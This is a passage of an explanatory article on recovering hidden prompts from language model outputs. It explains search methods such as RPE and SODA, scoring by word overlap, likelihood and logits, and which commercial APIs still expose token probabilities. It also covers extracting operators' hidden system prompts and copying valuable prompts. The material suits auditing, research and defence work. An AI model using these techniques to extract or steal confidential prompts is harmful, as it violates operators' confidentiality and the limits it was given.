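# Recovering prompts from a model's outputs by optimization and search

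## How a hidden prompt can be found by search

A language model produces text in response to a text called the prompt, which the people who read the response often do not see. A company that sells access to a chatbot may put its own instructions before whatever the customer types, and someone can publish a machine-written marketing plan without publishing the prompt behind it. Working back from outputs to the prompt is still called language model inversion, the name Morris, Zhao and colleagues gave it in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). They trained an inverter, a separate model that learns from many pairs of prompts and outputs to predict the prompt directly. Work on trained inverters has continued up to *PTP* (2026).

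The other approach is search, in which the searcher writes candidate prompts, runs them through a model, and keeps those whose outputs come closest to the observed ones. This requires no training, but it can require running the model a great many times.

*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2025) gives a small example in which the hidden prompt is about start-up ideas and the searcher has only the replies that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, gave to it. Li and Klabjan first showed GPT-3.5 a single reply and told it to infer the prompt. The guess contained parts of the original, but it also included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which appeared in that reply but not in the original prompt. It is hard to tell from a single reply which details the prompt required and which the model added.

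Five replies to the same instruction differ in their accidental details, which makes what they share easier to see. The second guess included "two", "AI" and "missions" from the original and left out customer service and data analytics, but it was still incomplete. So Li and Klabjan had the model write five guesses, ran each one, and kept the guess whose reply shared the most words with the five observed replies. That guess recovered more of the instruction. Running the guesses makes this a search, because the searcher can check each guess without seeing the hidden prompt.

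### What the searcher has to work with

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the Qwen-2.5 models have 151,936. To continue a text, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

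The software usually samples each token, meaning that it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the most probable token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Above zero, the same prompt can give different outputs.

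The probability of a whole reply y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in turn:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

A long reply has a tiny probability under most prompts, including the right one, so the probability is mainly useful for comparing prompts.

The searcher may have black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the searcher sends text and receives the model's output text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. In the most permissive case that Morris and colleagues consider, the searcher receives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. With white-box access, the searcher also has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which indicate how the score would change if the prompt changed slightly, and so in which direction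 to revise it.

The number of outputs matters too. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two situations. In one, the last participant in a chain of computers that jointly run a model sees a single output from somebody else's prompt. In the other, a customer of a web service sends many queries to a model with the same hidden system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and collects as many outputs as the service will return. The customer can average out chance details in individual replies, such as those that led to the wrong guess about start-ups from a single reply.

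### The loop

Nearly every search of this kind goes through the same steps:

1. Write a first set of candidate prompts. They can be random tokens or informed guesses; starting from a guess is a warm start.
2. Run each candidate through the model, preferably the model that produced the observed outputs.
3. Compute a score for how closely each candidate's output matches the observed outputs.
4. Keep the best candidates and revise them to make new ones.
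5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the match is perfect or the time or money runs out. Return the best candidate so far.

A trial call is any run of a model during the search. The full version of Li and Klabjan's method, RPE, starts with five candidate prompts. GPT-3.5 compares each candidate's reply with the observed replies, lists the differences, and rewrites the candidate based on them. The best five of the ten old and new prompts go on to the next round. After five rounds, the method returns the highest-scoring prompt.

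Other searches keep the loop and change what happens inside it. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Slander?*, revise their candidates blindly, replacing, inserting, deleting and swapping tokens at random and relying on the score to weed out the failures. A year later, in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), they used gradients to steer the revisions. The same paper has a compact way of writing the problem:

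x* = arg min over x′ of Φ(f(x′), y)

Here f is the language model, treated as a function from prompts to outputs. The hidden prompt is x, and x′ is any candidate prompt. The observed output is y = f(x), which may be text or a set of logits. The score Φ measures the distance between the candidate's output and the observed one. A score that rises with similarity, such as a count of shared words, works equally well with its sign reversed. "Arg min" means the candidate with the smallest distance, which is written x*.

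The hidden prompt x enters this formula only through y. The searcher wants a candidate close to x, and Li and Klabjan state their goal as a minimal difference between the recovered prompt and the original. Computing that difference requires the original, so the search uses the distance between outputs instead.

The substitution is safe only if Φ is zero when x′ is the hidden prompt and greater than zero for every other candidate. But if the model samples, even the hidden prompt will fail to reproduce its own earlier output most of the time, and so won't score zero. Two different prompts can also easily lead to the same short text, so a wrong candidate can get a perfect score of zero.

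### Why trying everything fails, and why search can still work

The simplest search would run every possible prompt. There are |V|ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 50,257 prompts of one token, about 2.5 billion of two, about 127 trillion of three, and roughly 10⁴⁷ of ten, the length of a short sentence. Qwen-2.5 has a larger vocabulary, which raises the number of two-token prompts to about 23 billion. In practice the searcher does not know n either, and has to try several lengths.

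Skapars and colleagues calculate that 100,000 brute-force tries would cover 0.004% of the possible two-token prompts. Their gradient method, SODA, found the exact two-token prompt every time in fewer than 1,000 steps. The conditions were favourable, because SODA had both the weights and the logits of TinyStories-33M, a very small model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Still, SODA always found the right prompt after trying less than a millionth of the possibilities, so it must have been getting information from its wrong guesses.

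An efficient search needs a score that gives partial credit, meaning one that improves when a candidate is partly right. If the score changed only when the whole prompt was right, each failed candidate would rule out only itself, and no strategy could do better than working through the list of possible prompts. If the score instead improved whenever any single token became right, regardless of the others, the searcher could find the first token by trying all 50,257 possibilities, then move on to the second. Finding two tokens would take about 100,000 tries, and finding ten would take about half a million.

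Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Tokens affect one another's meaning, so a correct token may not improve the score when the tokens around it are wrong, and a search can get stuck at a prompt that no single change improves. But outputs carry traces of individual words. Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities at later positions. A standard measure of difference that depends mostly on the most likely tokens could fall to zero farther from the swap, but the full lists of probabilities still differed when compared bit by bit. Much of the trace was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which would almost never appear in the text. A search that uses probabilities can therefore score partly correct prompts more finely than one that uses only text,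 and this difference in access largely explains why some searches succeed and others do not.

Partial credit can also lead the search away from the hidden prompt. Skapars and colleagues give an example in which the model is GPT-2 and the observed output is "Your face is ugly". A direct request for an insult gives that output a probability that rounds to zero, and the prompt "Your face is pretty." gives it about six in a million. Their search produced a jumble of unrelated English words and foreign characters that gives it 0.39. No user would have typed the jumble, but it scores far higher than the other two prompts.

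### Three meanings of success

Whether the jumble counts as a success depends on what the searcher was after, and the literature uses three standards.

Exact match, the strictest measure of success, requires the recovered prompt to equal the hidden prompt token for token. Skapars and colleagues recovered the exact ten-token fragment "I am trying to cut down on the chub" from output logits, using 100 different starting points. The fragment came from a Reddit comment and was cut off mid-word.

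It is easier to recover a prompt's meaning than its exact wording. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used the hidden prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil" to generate 100 outputs from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. They gave the outputs to GPT-4 and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 returned "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which keeps the topic but omits the number two and adds a garden.

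Researchers usually measure this kind of closeness by cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is near 1 when the texts are alike. But in *Was it Slander?*, random strings scored 0.70 against the hidden prompts before the search began, so a score of 0.8 is a much weaker result than it looks.

A recovered prompt is a functional match if it makes the model behave as the hidden prompt does, whatever its wording. Melamed and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search on the soil outputs, and it returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They measured how far each prompt's outputs were from those of the original, with zero meaning identical behaviour. GPT-4's readable question scored 19.4 and the garbled string scored 3.7. Skapars and colleagues use a looser test they call weak inversion,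 which a prompt passes if it makes the observed output at least as probable as the hidden prompt did.

An exact match also meets the other two standards. Otherwise, a prompt can meet one standard and fail another, as the soil example shows, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which standard was used. Exact match and cosine similarity also require the hidden prompt for comparison. Researchers have it because they hid it themselves, but someone searching for an unknown prompt has only the score.

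### Who wants hidden prompts

Developers want to recover prompts so that they can audit their models. *GPT, But Backwards* credits Jones and colleagues with the first proposal, in 2023, to audit a language model by inverting it. *Was it Slander?* gives a hypothetical example in which a user complains that a quiz-answering model insulted his children, and quotes the output but not the prompt. To answer the complaint, the developer has to find an input that produces the insult or show that none exists. Developers may also want to find backdoor triggers, which are phrases planted in the training data to set off harmful behaviour, or to learn how much private information about users their model's outputs reveal. Because they own the model, they can use white-box methods.

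Melamed and colleagues had a more theoretical interest in whether a prompt has to make sense to people in order to work. Morris and colleagues point out that secret prompts make deployed systems harder for outsiders to examine and regulate, so recovering them also has a public use.

Some people also recover prompts to steal them, since good prompts take time to write and are worth money (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Li and Klabjan tested whether a recovered prompt could be reused, starting with a marketing plan for an energy drink. They recovered a prompt from the plan, changed the product, and generated plans for three other products, including a smartphone for people over 65. In a blind comparison with plans from a standard template, college students preferred the plans from the recovered prompt in 19 of 21 votes. Seven votes per product are too few to estimate the size of the advantage.

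They did the same with song lyrics, using Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets" as the observed outputs, and won 31 of 42 votes. Neither song ever had a prompt, but that doesn't matter to the copier, who only needs a prompt that produces similar outputs. The developer with the complaint about the insult, however, may need to know what the user actually typed.

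## How candidate prompts are scored

The searcher scores a candidate prompt by comparing its outputs with those observed from the hidden prompt, and the comparison can be finer if the model's probabilities are available as well as the text. With only text from both prompts, the searcher can count shared words or compare meanings. If the model also gives probabilities when it runs the candidate, the searcher can calculate how likely the observed text was under that candidate. With probabilities from both prompts, the searcher can compare them number by number, which works far better than anything based on text.

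### Comparing texts

Li and Klabjan's method, RPE, uses ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score developed to grade automatic summaries. If an observed reply is "Water the soil and add compost" and a candidate prompt's reply is "Add compost to the soil", they share four of the six words in the observed reply (a recall of 0.67) and four of the five in the candidate's (a precision of 0.80). The usual version of the score combines the two by dividing twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both replies, which gives 8/11, or 0.73. The score doesn't account for word order or meaning, so "Mix in some organic matter" would score zero, although it is much the same advice.

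RPE compares a candidate's reply with each of five observed replies, which gives five ROUGE-1 scores. Suppose they are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.40. The mean is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.55. Li and Klabjan average these two numbers, so the candidate's final score is 0.475.

The closest of the five observed replies gets 60% of the weight, and each of the others gets 10%. This rule was chosen over the mean alone because a promising prompt may produce a reply that closely matches only one observed reply. The rule makes a large difference to the ranking. A candidate that scored 0.45 against every observed reply would lose, 0.45 to 0.475, to a candidate with a lower mean but a closer best match. However, the best match may be close because both replies contain the same accidental detail, and the five replies were collected to average such details out.

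An embedding-based score would replace the word count with the cosine similarity between the two replies' vectors. "Compost" and "organic matter" would count as close, so a candidate that produced the right advice in different words would get credit. But a list of two ways to aerate soil and a list of three would probably also have very similar vectors, even though the number of items matters for recovering the instruction.

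Cosine similarities also depend heavily on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan used them only to grade finished results against the hidden prompts. On their main test set of 100 prompts, with outputs from GPT-3.5, RPE's average similarity was 90.1% with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2% with another. This dependence matters less during a search, where the score only has to rank better candidates above worse ones.

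Melamed and colleagues chose a score that does not require the candidate prompt and the observed output to have similar meanings, because a chat model's reply is rarely a paraphrase of its prompt. Comparing the two directly would avoid running the model on the candidate. They point out that an earlier method, PEZ, did something like this for images, finding prompts whose vectors were close to those of a given picture.

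Comparing texts cannot recover an instruction that left no trace in them. One of Li and Klabjan's hidden prompts was an instruction to act as an artist who draws with keyboard characters, and the five observed outputs were identical drawings of a cat. Any prompt that produces the same drawing gets the same score, and RPE returned a request for a drawing of a cat.

### Noise from sampling

When a model samples its replies, the same candidate gets a different score each time. RPE runs each candidate once, so a good candidate can drop out because of one unlucky reply. Suppose that candidate A would average 0.50 over many runs and candidate B 0.45, and that single scores vary around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one run each, B outscores A about one time in four. Each fourfold increase in runs halves the noise in the average score, so averaging four runs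 of each candidate lowers that chance to about 8%, and averaging 16 lowers it to about 0.2%.

A search also tends to favor lucky candidates, because the candidate with the highest score is more likely than the rest to have had a lucky reply. In RPE, as Li and Klabjan describe it, a candidate that survives a round keeps its old score, so a lucky one can stay ahead until the end. Running the last five candidates another four times each before choosing could reduce this problem, and would take only 20 more trial calls.

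The observed outputs are themselves a sample, which adds a second source of noise that only more observed outputs can reduce. If all five observed replies about start-ups happened to mention cybersecurity, a candidate that asked for cybersecurity could score higher than the hidden prompt, however many times the searcher ran both.

Setting the temperature to zero, where the model allows it, makes the score repeatable, but the score still depends on a single reply. If the observed outputs were generated at a higher temperature, even the hidden prompt's zero-temperature reply may not match them especially well.

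### The probability of the observed output

A searcher who can read the model's probabilities can score a candidate prompt without sampling a reply. The searcher places the candidate x′ before an observed output y, passes the combined text through the model once, and multiplies the probabilities of the output tokens. The product is P(y | x′), which is the same on every run, apart from rounding. Skapars and colleagues used this probability as their score in *Was it Slander?*.

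Melamed and colleagues derived a version for many outputs, starting from the question of how differently two prompts make a model behave. Each prompt gives the model a probability distribution over all possible outputs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the candidate's distribution is from the hidden prompt's:

D(x ‖ x′) = E[ log P(d | x) − log P(d | x′) ]

Here x is the hidden prompt, d is a whole output, and E is the average over the outputs that the hidden prompt would produce. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Melamed and colleagues used this measure to compare the garbled soil prompt with GPT-4's readable question.

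Nobody can average over every possible output. But the observed outputs d₁ to d_N all came from the hidden prompt, so their average is an estimate of E:

D(x ‖ x′) ≈ (1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | x) − (1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | x′)

The searcher cannot compute the first sum, because it contains the hidden prompt x. However, it does not contain the candidate x′, so it is the same number for every candidate and cannot affect which one comes out best. Melamed and colleagues therefore drop it, along with the constant 1/N, which leaves a loss that the searcher can compute:

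L(x′) = − Σ log P(dᵢ | x′)

The candidate with the lowest loss is the one under which the observed outputs are most probable. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate.

An invented example with three observed outputs shows how this helps and hurts the searcher. Each entry is the logarithm of an output's probability.

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
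| Hidden prompt | −40 | −50 | −45 | −45 |
| Candidate A | −44 | −53 | −50 | −49 |
| Candidate B | −60 | −52 | −47 | −53 |

The estimated divergence is 4 for A and 8 for B. The searcher does not have the first row but can tell from the other two that A is better by 4. B is better on two of the three outputs but loses overall because it makes the first one so improbable. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so one very unlikely output can ruin a candidate's score.

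Without the first row, though, the searcher cannot tell how far A is from a perfect match. A loss of 147 (three times 49) might be excellent or poor, depending on how predictable the outputs were to begin with, so the searcher cannot use the loss to decide when to stop.

With a single output, the best candidate is whatever prompt makes that text most probable, which is how the search on GPT-2 arrived at a jumble of words for "Your face is ugly". A candidate that forces one particular text scores poorly when it is tested on several different outputs. The estimate also gets closer to the true divergence as the number of outputs grows.

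Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it limits how differently two prompts can behave in practice. Pinsker's inequality shows that the probability of a given kind of output (say, a reply that mentions compost) can differ between the two prompts by at most the square root of half the divergence. This limit is informative only when the divergence is below 2, because above that it is more than 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Only one of the five garbled prompts they give as opening examples has a divergence below 2, and its divergence of 1.6 still allows a difference of up to 0.89. The low divergences are good evidence that those prompts are closer to the originals than GPT-4's guesses were, but they do not prove that the prompts behave alike.

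### SODA's two scores

SODA, the gradient method of Skapars and colleagues, uses scores that the hidden prompt itself brings to zero, so the search can recognise a perfect match. The one for observed text assumes greedy decoding:

Φ_text = Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

At each position, the score takes the probability of the most probable token under the candidate prompt and subtracts the probability of the token that actually appeared. Suppose the observed token is "soil", with probability 0.30, and the most probable token is "garden", with 0.45. The position then adds 0.15 to the score. If "soil" is the most probable token, the position adds nothing, even if its probability is only 0.20, whereas a likelihood score would still penalize that low probability. The probabilities at each position are computed from the observed earlier tokens rather than those the candidate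 would have produced, so one wrong token does not affect the comparison at later positions.

If the software sampled the output instead of decoding greedily, even the hidden prompt scores above zero wherever the chosen token was not the most probable one. Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding is uncommon in deployed systems and leave sampled text to future work. Even under greedy decoding, a wrong prompt can score zero, because the text shows only which token was most probable at each position, not by how much.

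All this score needs from the hidden prompt is its output text, but computing the score requires the model's probabilities for every candidate prompt. SODA also requires the model's weights. A "text-only" result for SODA therefore involves much more access to the model than one for RPE, which doesn't use the model's internals.

For observed logits, Skapars and colleagues compare the two prompts' probabilities directly:

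Φ_logit = Σᵢ d( p(a | x′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), p(a | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

In this formula, d is a distance between two lists of next-token probabilities, each covering every token a, and is zero when the lists are identical. The second list depends on the hidden prompt x, but the searcher can compute it without knowing x because the observed output includes the model's logits. Greedy decoding is no longer necessary, because random sampling does not affect these probabilities.

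This score instead assumes that no two prompts lead to the same probabilities. Skapars and colleagues base this assumption on a 2026 theoretical result by Nikolaou and colleagues about models' internal representations, and they found no false matches in their own tests with full logits.

A searcher who expects the hidden prompt to be ordinary language can add a fluency penalty to any of these scores. The penalty is the negative log probability that the model gives to the candidate's own tokens, so gibberish receives a large penalty. The hidden prompt then no longer scores exactly zero, because even a fluent sentence receives some penalty. In SODA's tests on TinyStories-33M, with logits and prompts of up to ten tokens, the penalty raised exact matches from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories like those the model had trained on, but lowered them from 79.5% to 75.3% on random tokens. Melamed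 and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their gradient-guided search on Vicuna-7B, and it improved the functional match for only about 30 of 100 prompts. The penalty helps recover the original wording if that wording was natural, but gibberish can work better when the prompt only has to behave like the original.

### Scoring only the first part of an output

Scoring a long output takes a lot of computation, and a bad candidate often fails to match even the first few tokens. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues therefore use what they call progressive search, which starts by scoring only the first output token and adds more as the search continues. In a 1,000-round search on a 100-token output, it scores only the first token for the first nine rounds, the first 51 tokens at round 500, and all 100 at the end.

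They tested progressive scoring from random starting prompts, with hidden prompts of fewer than 15 tokens and a limit of 350 minutes. The paper's test models were GPT-2 and a compressed Llama-2-Chat with seven billion parameters. Progressive scoring let their genetic search evaluate about 96,000 candidates instead of 73,000. The search found a prompt that made the observed output at least as probable as the hidden prompt did in 42% of cases, compared with 33% when it scored the full output throughout.

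The saving from progressive scoring looks real but small. The difference amounts to about three of the 30 hidden prompts, and the progressive runs happened to start from a better position, at 18% against 13%. They improved by 24 points during the search, while the runs without progressive scoring improved by 20. A second search method, which moves candidates through an embedding space, improved by 22 points with progressive scoring and 16 without.

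### How much information the score needs

Skapars and colleagues also measured how SODA's success depends on what the searcher observes. They hid random prompts of one to three tokens from TinyStories-33M, gave SODA 1,000 steps for each, and varied both the number of output tokens and the number of logits per token. These are some of the exact-match rates, in per cent:

| Logits observed per output token | 1 output token | 5 output tokens | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
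|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

SODA recovered the right prompt 99.9% of the time when it had all the logits for one output token, but only 16.7% of the time when it had 100 tokens of text. Increasing the text from 25 tokens to 100 raised the success rate by only about two percentage points. When SODA had only a few tokens of text, most of the prompts that reached a perfect score were wrong.

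However, the searcher needs only a small fraction of the logits. For a single output token, the top 100 logits, which cover 0.2% of the vocabulary, were enough to reach a rate of 91.8%. Even one logit per token makes a large difference. With 100 output tokens, adding the logit of the most likely token at each position to the text raised the rate from 16.7% to 69.0%. The text shows only which token was chosen, while the logit adds the model's score for that token, which varies from prompt to prompt even when the chosen token does not.

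When all the logits were available, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 94.1% as the output grew from one token to 100. Every run had 1,000 steps, and the longer sums may have made the score harder to minimise in that time. Longer outputs also take more computation, so with full logits it is best to score only the first token.

The prompts were very short and the model very small, and SODA had access to the model's weights throughout, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But Skapars and colleagues conclude that withholding logits is an effective, though incomplete, defence against inversion.

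### Which commercial models still reveal token probabilities

Skapars and colleagues listed the interfaces for OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of ones that exposed token probabilities. By late 2026, OpenAI and Google no longer provided token probabilities for several of their newer models.

According to OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for one of its APIs, developers can get the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. A chosen token outside the top 20 gets a placeholder value of −9999. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, the working it does before it answers. Developers can switch off reasoning on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

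Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a similar setting, also with a maximum of 20 tokens. In an early 2026 forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for log probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun returning an error. J_Kvt later reported the same problem with Gemini 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities. The reply on Google's forum was that Gemini 3 models no longer return log probabilities and that this is intentional.

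Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's SDK. This route ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

The temperature setting is disappearing too. Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. Firebase's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese edition of a Google guide to model settings, lists temperature as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models. People searching for prompts on these models cannot request greedy decoding, so they must run each candidate repeatedly to account for sampling noise. SODA's text score also relies on an assumption they cannot enforce.

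Even when an interface returns probabilities, they may not be the ones a likelihood score requires. The score requires the probability of the observed output given a candidate prompt, but OpenAI provides probabilities for the tokens of the reply the model has just generated. Once that reply differs from the observed output, the probabilities at later positions are conditioned on different text and are no longer comparable.

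Reasoning also makes candidate prompts harder to score. The probability of a reply now depends on reasoning that the searcher may not see, and a full calculation would have to average over all the reasoning the model might have produced before replying. The inversion problem itself is unchanged, as Skapars and colleagues argue, because the model still turns an input text into an output text.

Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer faces none of these restrictions and can read every logit. Skapars and colleagues note that the interface of llama.cpp, a popular program for this, can highlight each token of a reply according to its probability, so even a screenshot might give a searcher more information than the text alone.

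## Language models that propose and revise prompts

A score can only rank the candidates that the searcher tries, and almost every random string of tokens is a useless candidate. A language model can propose better ones because it writes fluent instructions and can often infer from a reply what kind of request prompted it.

The technique comes from automatic prompt engineering, which aims to find an instruction that makes a model good at some task. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2023) had a language model read examples of the task, write several instructions that would fit them, and test each one. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting, 2024) repeated the process over many rounds. In each round, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the model sees earlier prompts with their scores, along with some examples from the data, and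 writes new prompts.

Prompt recovery uses the same procedure but scores candidates by how similar their outputs are to the observed ones, instead of by the number of right answers. It also has less data to work from. According to Li and Klabjan, prompt optimizers start from a known task and typically need more than 50 input-output pairs, while their own method, RPE, uses five outputs and no inputs. RPE must also handle tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a marketing plan.

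Prompt recovery also has a different aim from prompt engineering. A prompt engineer will accept any instruction that works, preferably better than the old one, but in recovery, a prompt that works better than the hidden one is an error. If the hidden prompt was vague and led to rambling replies, the recovered prompt should be vague too, and a language model may tend to write a clearer one.

### From one guess to repeated revision

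Li and Klabjan built RPE up in four versions.

| Version | Observed replies | Candidate prompts | How it chooses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess from one reply | 1 | 1 | Returns the only guess |
| One guess from five replies | 5 | 1 | Returns the only guess |
| Five guesses with selection | 5 | 5 | Runs each guess and returns the highest-scoring one |
| Full version | 5 | 5, revised over five rounds | Returns the highest-scoring prompt after the last round |

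The start-up example went through the first three versions, from a guess that included details from a single reply to a choice among five tested guesses. Testing several guesses helps because checking a guess is easier than making a good one. One of the five may be close to the hidden prompt, and scoring them can identify it even if the model can't tell which it is.

GPT-3.5 proposed and revised the prompts in every experiment, including those in which Llama-2 Chat had produced the observed outputs. On the main test set of 100 prompts, the average cosine similarity between recovered and hidden prompts was only slightly lower for outputs from Llama-2 Chat (78.6%) than for outputs from GPT-3.5 (80.1%). This suggests that someone who finds a text online may be able to recover its prompt without knowing which model wrote it, although both models tested were general-purpose chat models of about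 the same generation.

### One round of revision

To illustrate the full version, suppose a searcher has five replies to the hidden prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", which comes from the tests by Melamed and colleagues. One candidate is GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?". The replies and scores in this example are invented.

1. The model runs the candidate. The reply lists six methods and opens with advice on garden beds.
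2. The model compares this reply with the five observed replies and lists the differences. The observed replies are shorter, they give two methods each, and none of them mentions a garden.
3. The model summarizes the differences: the reply should be shorter, give exactly two methods, and apply to soil in general.
4. With the summary as a guide, the model rewrites the candidate as "Give two ways to aerate soil."
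5. The model runs the new prompt. The reply shares more words with the observed replies, and the score rises from 0.34 to 0.56.

The other four candidates go through the same steps, and the best five of the ten prompts survive.

| Candidate | Old score | Score after revision | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (garden question) | 0.34 | 0.56 | The revision |
| B | 0.41 | 0.40 | The old version |
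| C | 0.38 | 0.47 | The revision |
| D | 0.29 | 0.31 | Neither |
| E | 0.44 | 0.43 | Both |

B's revision scored slightly worse than the old version, so the search keeps the old version. Because old prompts are ranked alongside new ones, a bad revision wastes some trial calls but cannot lower the best score so far. Candidate D was eliminated even though its score improved.

RPE keeps both versions of E, although they are probably almost the same prompt. If this happens round after round, all five candidates may come from one early guess, and a misreading in that guess becomes hard to correct. Genetic algorithms inspired Li and Klabjan's method, but RPE revises each candidate separately and never combines parts of two.

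The list of differences gives each revision a purpose, unlike random changes to tokens. But some of the differences are accidents of sampling. If the candidate's one reply happened to mention earthworms, the summary might list them as something to remove, and the next prompt might forbid them. The ban would lower that prompt's score only if it made the reply less like the observed ones.

Researchers call this written feedback a textual gradient, by analogy with the gradients used in numerical optimization. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that methods based on such feedback often improve performance, but that the analogy does not accurately explain their behavior. A numerical gradient gives the direction in which a small change reduces the error fastest, but a model's advice on how to rewrite a prompt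 may not reduce it at all. RPE therefore needs to test every revision before accepting it.

### What each part of RPE contributes

Li and Klabjan removed or changed parts of their method to see what each contributes, a test called an ablation. The full version did best on all three test sets. Among the versions without revision, the one that chose from five guesses did best. Changing the full version's score to only the mean overlap or only the best overlap made the recovered prompts worse.

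The ablation does not separate the value of revision from the value of extra tries. One version selects from only five guesses, while the full version tests 30 prompts, five at the start and five more in each of five rounds. Thirty tries would probably beat five even if the revisions were aimless. To find out what revision adds, Li and Klabjan could have had GPT-3.5 write 30 independent guesses and kept the best.

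Hu and colleagues compared two versions of their search method, in which a model puts a numerically optimized prompt into words. One version built the wording sentence by sentence, using the score to decide which sentences to keep. The other picked the best of an equal number of complete attempts. Each recovered the key content of the hidden prompt in 18 of 20 runs, which suggests that selecting among complete attempts can account for most of the method's success when the model's guesses are already good.

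The kind of prompt also matters. Li and Klabjan drew their main test set equally from five public collections, which include math problems, trick questions and creative writing tasks. RPE did best on this set, partly because models tend to repeat a math problem while solving it. A second set of 100 simple instructions was harder because the replies often elaborated on them, which made the original request less obvious.

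The hardest set contained 100 instructions to play a role, such as a food critic. Average similarity on this set was 7.1% lower than on the main set for GPT-3.5 outputs and 3.6% lower for Llama-2 Chat outputs. Many of these instructions restrict what the model may write, for example by forbidding explanations, which often contain clues to the prompt.

### A prompt that contains its own answer

The instruction to draw only with keyboard characters is an extreme restriction on the output. Li and Klabjan show that, for this case, RPE returned a prompt for "the following ASCII art of a cat", with the observed drawing pasted in after it.

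That answer shows a weakness in any score based on output text. If a prompt quotes an observed reply with an instruction to repeat it, the model will reproduce that reply almost perfectly. Suppose that the hidden prompt's replies have an average word overlap of 0.50 with one another, and that a new reply's best match among the five observed ones is 0.55. Under RPE's rule, the hidden prompt would score 0.525. A reply from the prompt that quotes one observed reply would match that reply at 1.00 and the other four at about 0.50. Its mean would be 0.60 and its score 0.80, well above the hidden prompt's 0.525.

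RPE seldom has this problem when the replies are ordinary text, because GPT-3.5 usually proposes prompts a person would type. Its training on human writing keeps the search among plausible prompts, which the score alone does not do. A search that changes tokens at random lacks this constraint unless it includes a penalty for unnatural text.

### Reusing the recovered prompts

Li and Klabjan compared recovered prompts with standard templates in a blind test that covered video games, marketing plans and song lyrics. For the games, they recovered a prompt from the design of *Don't Starve*, a survival game, and changed it to request a combat game based on Greek mythology, a kart racer and a first-person shooter. The students preferred the resulting designs in 16 of 21 votes. Across all three kinds of text, they preferred the results of the recovered prompts in 66 of 84 votes.

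Only seven students voted on each pair of texts, but the majority chose the text from the recovered prompt in all 12 pairs, three of them by 4 votes to 3. It would be surprising to get such a consistent result by chance. However, the 12 pairs come from only four recovered prompts, two of them from songs, so it is hard to say how well the result would hold for other texts.

The template was also a fairly weak baseline. A copier could paste the energy-drink plan into a chatbot and ask for a similar plan for a smartphone, without recovering a prompt. The students saw no texts made this way, so their votes cannot show whether recovering the prompt was worth the effort.

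### Clues from the model's uncertainty

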